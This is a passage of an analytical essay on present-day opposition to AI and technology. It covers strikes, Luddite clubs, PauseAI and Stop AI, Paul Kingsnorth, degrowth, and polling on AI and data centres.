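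Recent disputes over AI fit Merchant's reading better than Sale's. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract they won, studios cannot treat an AI program as a writer or make writers use one, but a writer may use one if the studio agrees. In January 2023, three American artists sued companies whose image generators were trained on their work without permission. Contracts and payments could settle much of this, but they would not address Sale's complaint. Today's protesters share the neo-Luddites' suspicion that machines benefit their owners, but trade unionists have held it for two centuries.

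The revival among young people began in 2021, when Logan Lane, a high-school student in Brooklyn, gave up her smartphone and started a Luddite Club with friends. Its early members admired *Player Piano*, Kurt Vonnegut's 1952 novel about a society run by machines and engineers. NPR reports that similar clubs are spreading on college campuses, and that many members worry about what social media does to mental health. In June 2026 anonymous activists in New York organised the "Summer of Ludd", a series of events free of social media.

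TechRadar's *The Gen Z 'Neo-Luddism' movement is right about the downsides of technology* objects that opting out is increasingly a privilege. This is partly right, because many employers and banks now assume that everyone has a smartphone. Chellis Glendinning faced the same difficulty, as most of her circle eventually got mobile phones. But the only known links between the students and that circle are the name and a similar wish to opt out. The New York organisers are anonymous, so a personal connection cannot be ruled out.

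### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 because reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had made him fear that superintelligent machines might kill everyone. The group holds lawful protests and lobbies for a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show the systems are safe.

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organisation, came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. She had previously researched the welfare of wild animals, a field in which some people hope to reduce suffering by intervening in nature. Most deep ecologists would strongly object to that idea, because it could mean managing every forest for the welfare of its animals.

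Activists founded Stop AI in California in 2024. The group wants a permanent ban on machines that surpass people at most tasks. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. Their demand is close to Joy's proposal of relinquishment, but their fear of superintelligence comes mainly from AI risk research that developed among transhumanists. The ideas behind PauseAI and Stop AI therefore come more from people who argued against Joy in 2000 than from people who agreed with him.

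One argument used by supporters of Stop AI does resemble the older movement's. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser who has worked with the group, argues that machines able to maintain and reproduce themselves would gradually change the environment to suit their own needs, whatever their designers intended, and that organic life would die out because it needs quite different conditions. This is similar to Kaczynski's theory of competition and to Bell's fear that there could be only one winner. But Ellen takes the argument from Forrest Landry, an American philosopher, so the resemblance is not evidence that it came from the older movement.

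### Kingsnorth on limits

The English writer Paul Kingsnorth has much closer ties to the older movement. He joined protests against new roads in the early 1990s and later became deputy editor of *The Ecologist*. The magazine's founder, Edward Goldsmith, had edited a book against economic globalisation with Mander in 1996. In 2009 Kingsnorth co-founded the Dark Mountain Project, a network of writers who no longer believed that environmentalists could save industrial civilisation.

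In his 2012 essay *Dark Ecology*, Kingsnorth lists Ellul, Mander and Sale among the thinkers he admires. He had also begun to read Kaczynski, whose case he found "worryingly convincing". Kingsnorth did not want to agree with a murderer, and he says anyone who sends bombs is wasting their time.

His argument about limits rests on the "progress trap", an idea he takes from the Canadian writer Ronald Wright. People make an improvement that works in the short term, and by the time they discover its cost they depend on it. They then need another improvement to deal with the consequences. Kingsnorth gives a series of examples:

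1. Prehistoric hunters became so good at killing large animals that they ran out of them.
2. People turned to farming because they had to, and their health got worse.
3. In the 20th century, new crop varieties and pesticides fed a larger population but damaged soil and wildlife.
4. Companies now offer genetically engineered crops as the solution to that damage.

He said he would bet a lot of money that in forty years people would be using the same arguments for another technology, perhaps meat grown in vats. Like Sale, he expected civilisation to collapse, but he thought it might take decades or longer.

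A series of problems is not necessarily a trap. When governments phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, manufacturers switched to substitutes that turned out to warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too. That fits Kingsnorth's pattern, except that the world was better off after each step. Kingsnorth also concedes that the new crops may have fed a billion people who would otherwise have starved. Someone who thinks that was worth the damage can accept his whole account of history and still want the next improvement. His case is stronger where a technology is hard to withdraw and its harms appear late, which may be true of AI.

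Kingsnorth keeps deep ecology's central belief that nature "has a value beyond utility". He values the Amazon forest because it is "self-willed", which is how Sessions defined wildness, and he accepts that people have lived there for thousands of years. Unlike Naess and Sessions, who wanted governments to change their policies, he thinks nobody can reform "the machine" and that conventional campaigning is a waste of time. He recommends withdrawing from the struggle, protecting whatever wild life one can, working with one's hands, and building refuges for skills and creatures that might otherwise disappear.

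Paul Kingsnorth joined the Orthodox Church in 2021. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he describes a combination of technology, money and state power that removes every limit on human desire, and he treats AI as a spiritual danger as well as a practical one. He argues instead for attachment to the past, a people, a place and prayer. The book's subtitle, *On the Unmaking of Humanity*, shows how far his emphasis has moved from wild nature towards human nature, which brings him closer to McKibben. His advice to withdraw may help his readers live better, but it won't stop data centres from running. Only Anti-Tech Resistance, which follows Kaczynski's programme, descends as clearly from this movement.

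### The degrowth split

Advocates of degrowth want rich countries to produce and consume less. Serge Latouche, a French economist influenced by Ellul, called in 2009 for a moratorium on technological innovation. Jason Hickel, now one of the best-known advocates, wrote in 2023 that degrowth scholarship "embraces technological change", as long as the change is feasible, ecologically sound and socially just.

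Max Wilbert, an American environmental activist who quotes both men, sees this as a retreat. He complains that Hickel's article included a photograph of a bullet train, because building railways takes huge quantities of mined metal and trains carry much of the world's coal and timber. Wilbert wants people to reject technological development altogether. He borrows Winner's phrase "technological somnambulism" to describe how society accepts new machines without thinking.

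The gap between Latouche and Hickel is smaller than Wilbert suggests. Latouche wanted the moratorium on invention to last only while society took stock of existing technology and redirected research. Hickel's three conditions could rule out a great deal, including a gas-powered data centre that mainly serves advertisers. But Hickel would judge each technology separately, whereas Wilbert, like Kaczynski, objects to the whole direction of technological development.

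| Strand | People and organisations | Money | Texts | Arguments | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre campaigns | Friends of the Earth, nationally | None known | Mander, occasionally | Local control; otherwise bills, water and noise | Slight |
| Labour and artists | None known | None known | The same history, read differently | Machines serve their owners | Resemblance |
| Young Luddites | None known | None known | None known | Refusal of harmful devices | Mostly the name |
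| PauseAI and Stop AI | Mainly from AI safety | None known | Bostrom | Joy's fear of extinction | Resemblance |
| Kingsnorth | *The Ecologist* | None known | Ellul, Mander, Sale, Kaczynski | Limits and the value of wild nature | Clear |
| Degrowth | None known | None known | Ellul, for Latouche | Limits to growth; for Latouche, a moratorium | Partial |

The funding column is empty partly because small groups seldom publish their accounts. Doug Tompkins, who funded much of the neo-Luddites' work in the 1990s, died in 2015.

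### What people tell pollsters

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the spread of AI into everyday life worried 52% of them more than it excited them, compared with 37% in 2021. Only 9% felt more excitement than concern. Pew also found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

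A year earlier, in June 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults and asked those who saw high risks for society to explain why in their own words. *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports that the most common answer, given by 27% of this group, was that AI weakens human abilities and relationships. Another 18% mentioned false information, 17% mentioned control and 11% mentioned crime and other misuse. One man quoted under "control" worried that society would regulate AI too slowly, so the category covered more than runaway machines. Neither damage to nature nor human extinction appears among these leading reasons.

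The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025. Respondents chose the harms that personally concerned them from a list of 20, then rated how worried they were. Job loss worried 64%, becoming unable to think without AI worried 56%, and misinformation worried 52%. More people were worried about criminals, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Anthropic has a commercial interest in public opinion of AI, but Pew's survey results are similar.

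The number of people who seem to fear extinction depends heavily on how the question is worded. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll that raised the idea directly, 61% of 4,415 American adults agreed that AI could threaten humanity's future. Many people accept the possibility when someone suggests it, but far fewer raise it themselves. PauseAI can fairly claim that much of the public shares its fear, but not that this fear is the main reason people oppose AI.

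People have different worries about data centres. In March 2026 Gallup asked 1,000 adults whether they would favour or oppose building an AI data centre in their area, and 71% were opposed, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power station. In April it asked a separate group for their reasons. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. About a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, a similar share mentioned higher bills and other costs, and 16% mentioned pollution. Most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI itself.

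Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports that 54% of 10,548 adults surveyed in July and August said data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. Half said they were mostly bad for home energy costs. But respondents could have taken "the environment" to mean a forest, the air outside their house or the level of the local reservoir. None of these surveys asked whether nature has value apart from its use to people, so they cannot show how many Americans agree with Naess.

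Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) provides the best evidence that opposition to data centres is separate from opposition to AI. The survey covered 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July. Opposition to new data centres nearby had risen from 49% to 61% since the spring, while the share who expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years had stayed at 39%. Frequent AI users were much less pessimistic about AI than people who never used it, but about as likely to oppose a data centre.

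### Technologists against environmentalists

*A New Political Compass*, by the Stanford political scientist Dan Zimmer, argues that a conflict between technologists and environmentalists is beginning to cut across the division between left and right. Zimmer calls the two sides "Up" and "Down", adapting the terms from the transhumanist FM-2030, who published the manifesto "Up-Wingers" in 1973. The Up side sees life as information processing that machines could carry on and spread through space, while the Down side sees it as a complex system on Earth that humans should keep in balance. Zimmer places Dark Mountain at the far end of Down.

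This describes the quarrel between Kurzweil and Sessions well, but it fits the present politics of AI less well. Zimmer puts the Future of Life Institute on the Up side, yet the institute organised the October 2025 letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. He also quotes Yudkowsky's view that humanity's only responsibility is to create something smarter than itself, which Yudkowsky abandoned long ago. Some of the strongest opposition to advanced AI now comes from people who would like humanity to survive and eventually settle the stars.

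Zimmer accepts that his scheme covers only people who care more about life as a whole than about human welfare. Most voters are not in that group. In Gallup's survey, 78% of people who worried about the quality of the environment opposed a local data centre, but so did 52% of those who did not worry about it. Annenberg found majorities against local data centres among both Democrats (69%) and Republicans (54%).

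Many opponents would also accept a data centre that ran on cleaner electricity. *POLLING MEMO*, by Climate Power, an American group that campaigns for action on climate change, reports that support rises dramatically when the electricity comes from renewable energy. The group has an interest in that result, but the result fits the reasons people gave Gallup. A deep ecologist who objected to replacing nature with machines would have less reason to change sides, particularly if the electricity came from solar panels covering a desert.

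The critics of AI do not form a single camp either. In Illinois, talks on a bill to regulate data centres' use of water and energy broke down in autumn 2026. Capitol News Illinois' *Data center inaction* (2026) reports that environmental campaigners blamed proposals from organised labour as well as the industry. Construction workers may want the jobs data centres bring, even while screenwriters strike over the programs that will run in them.
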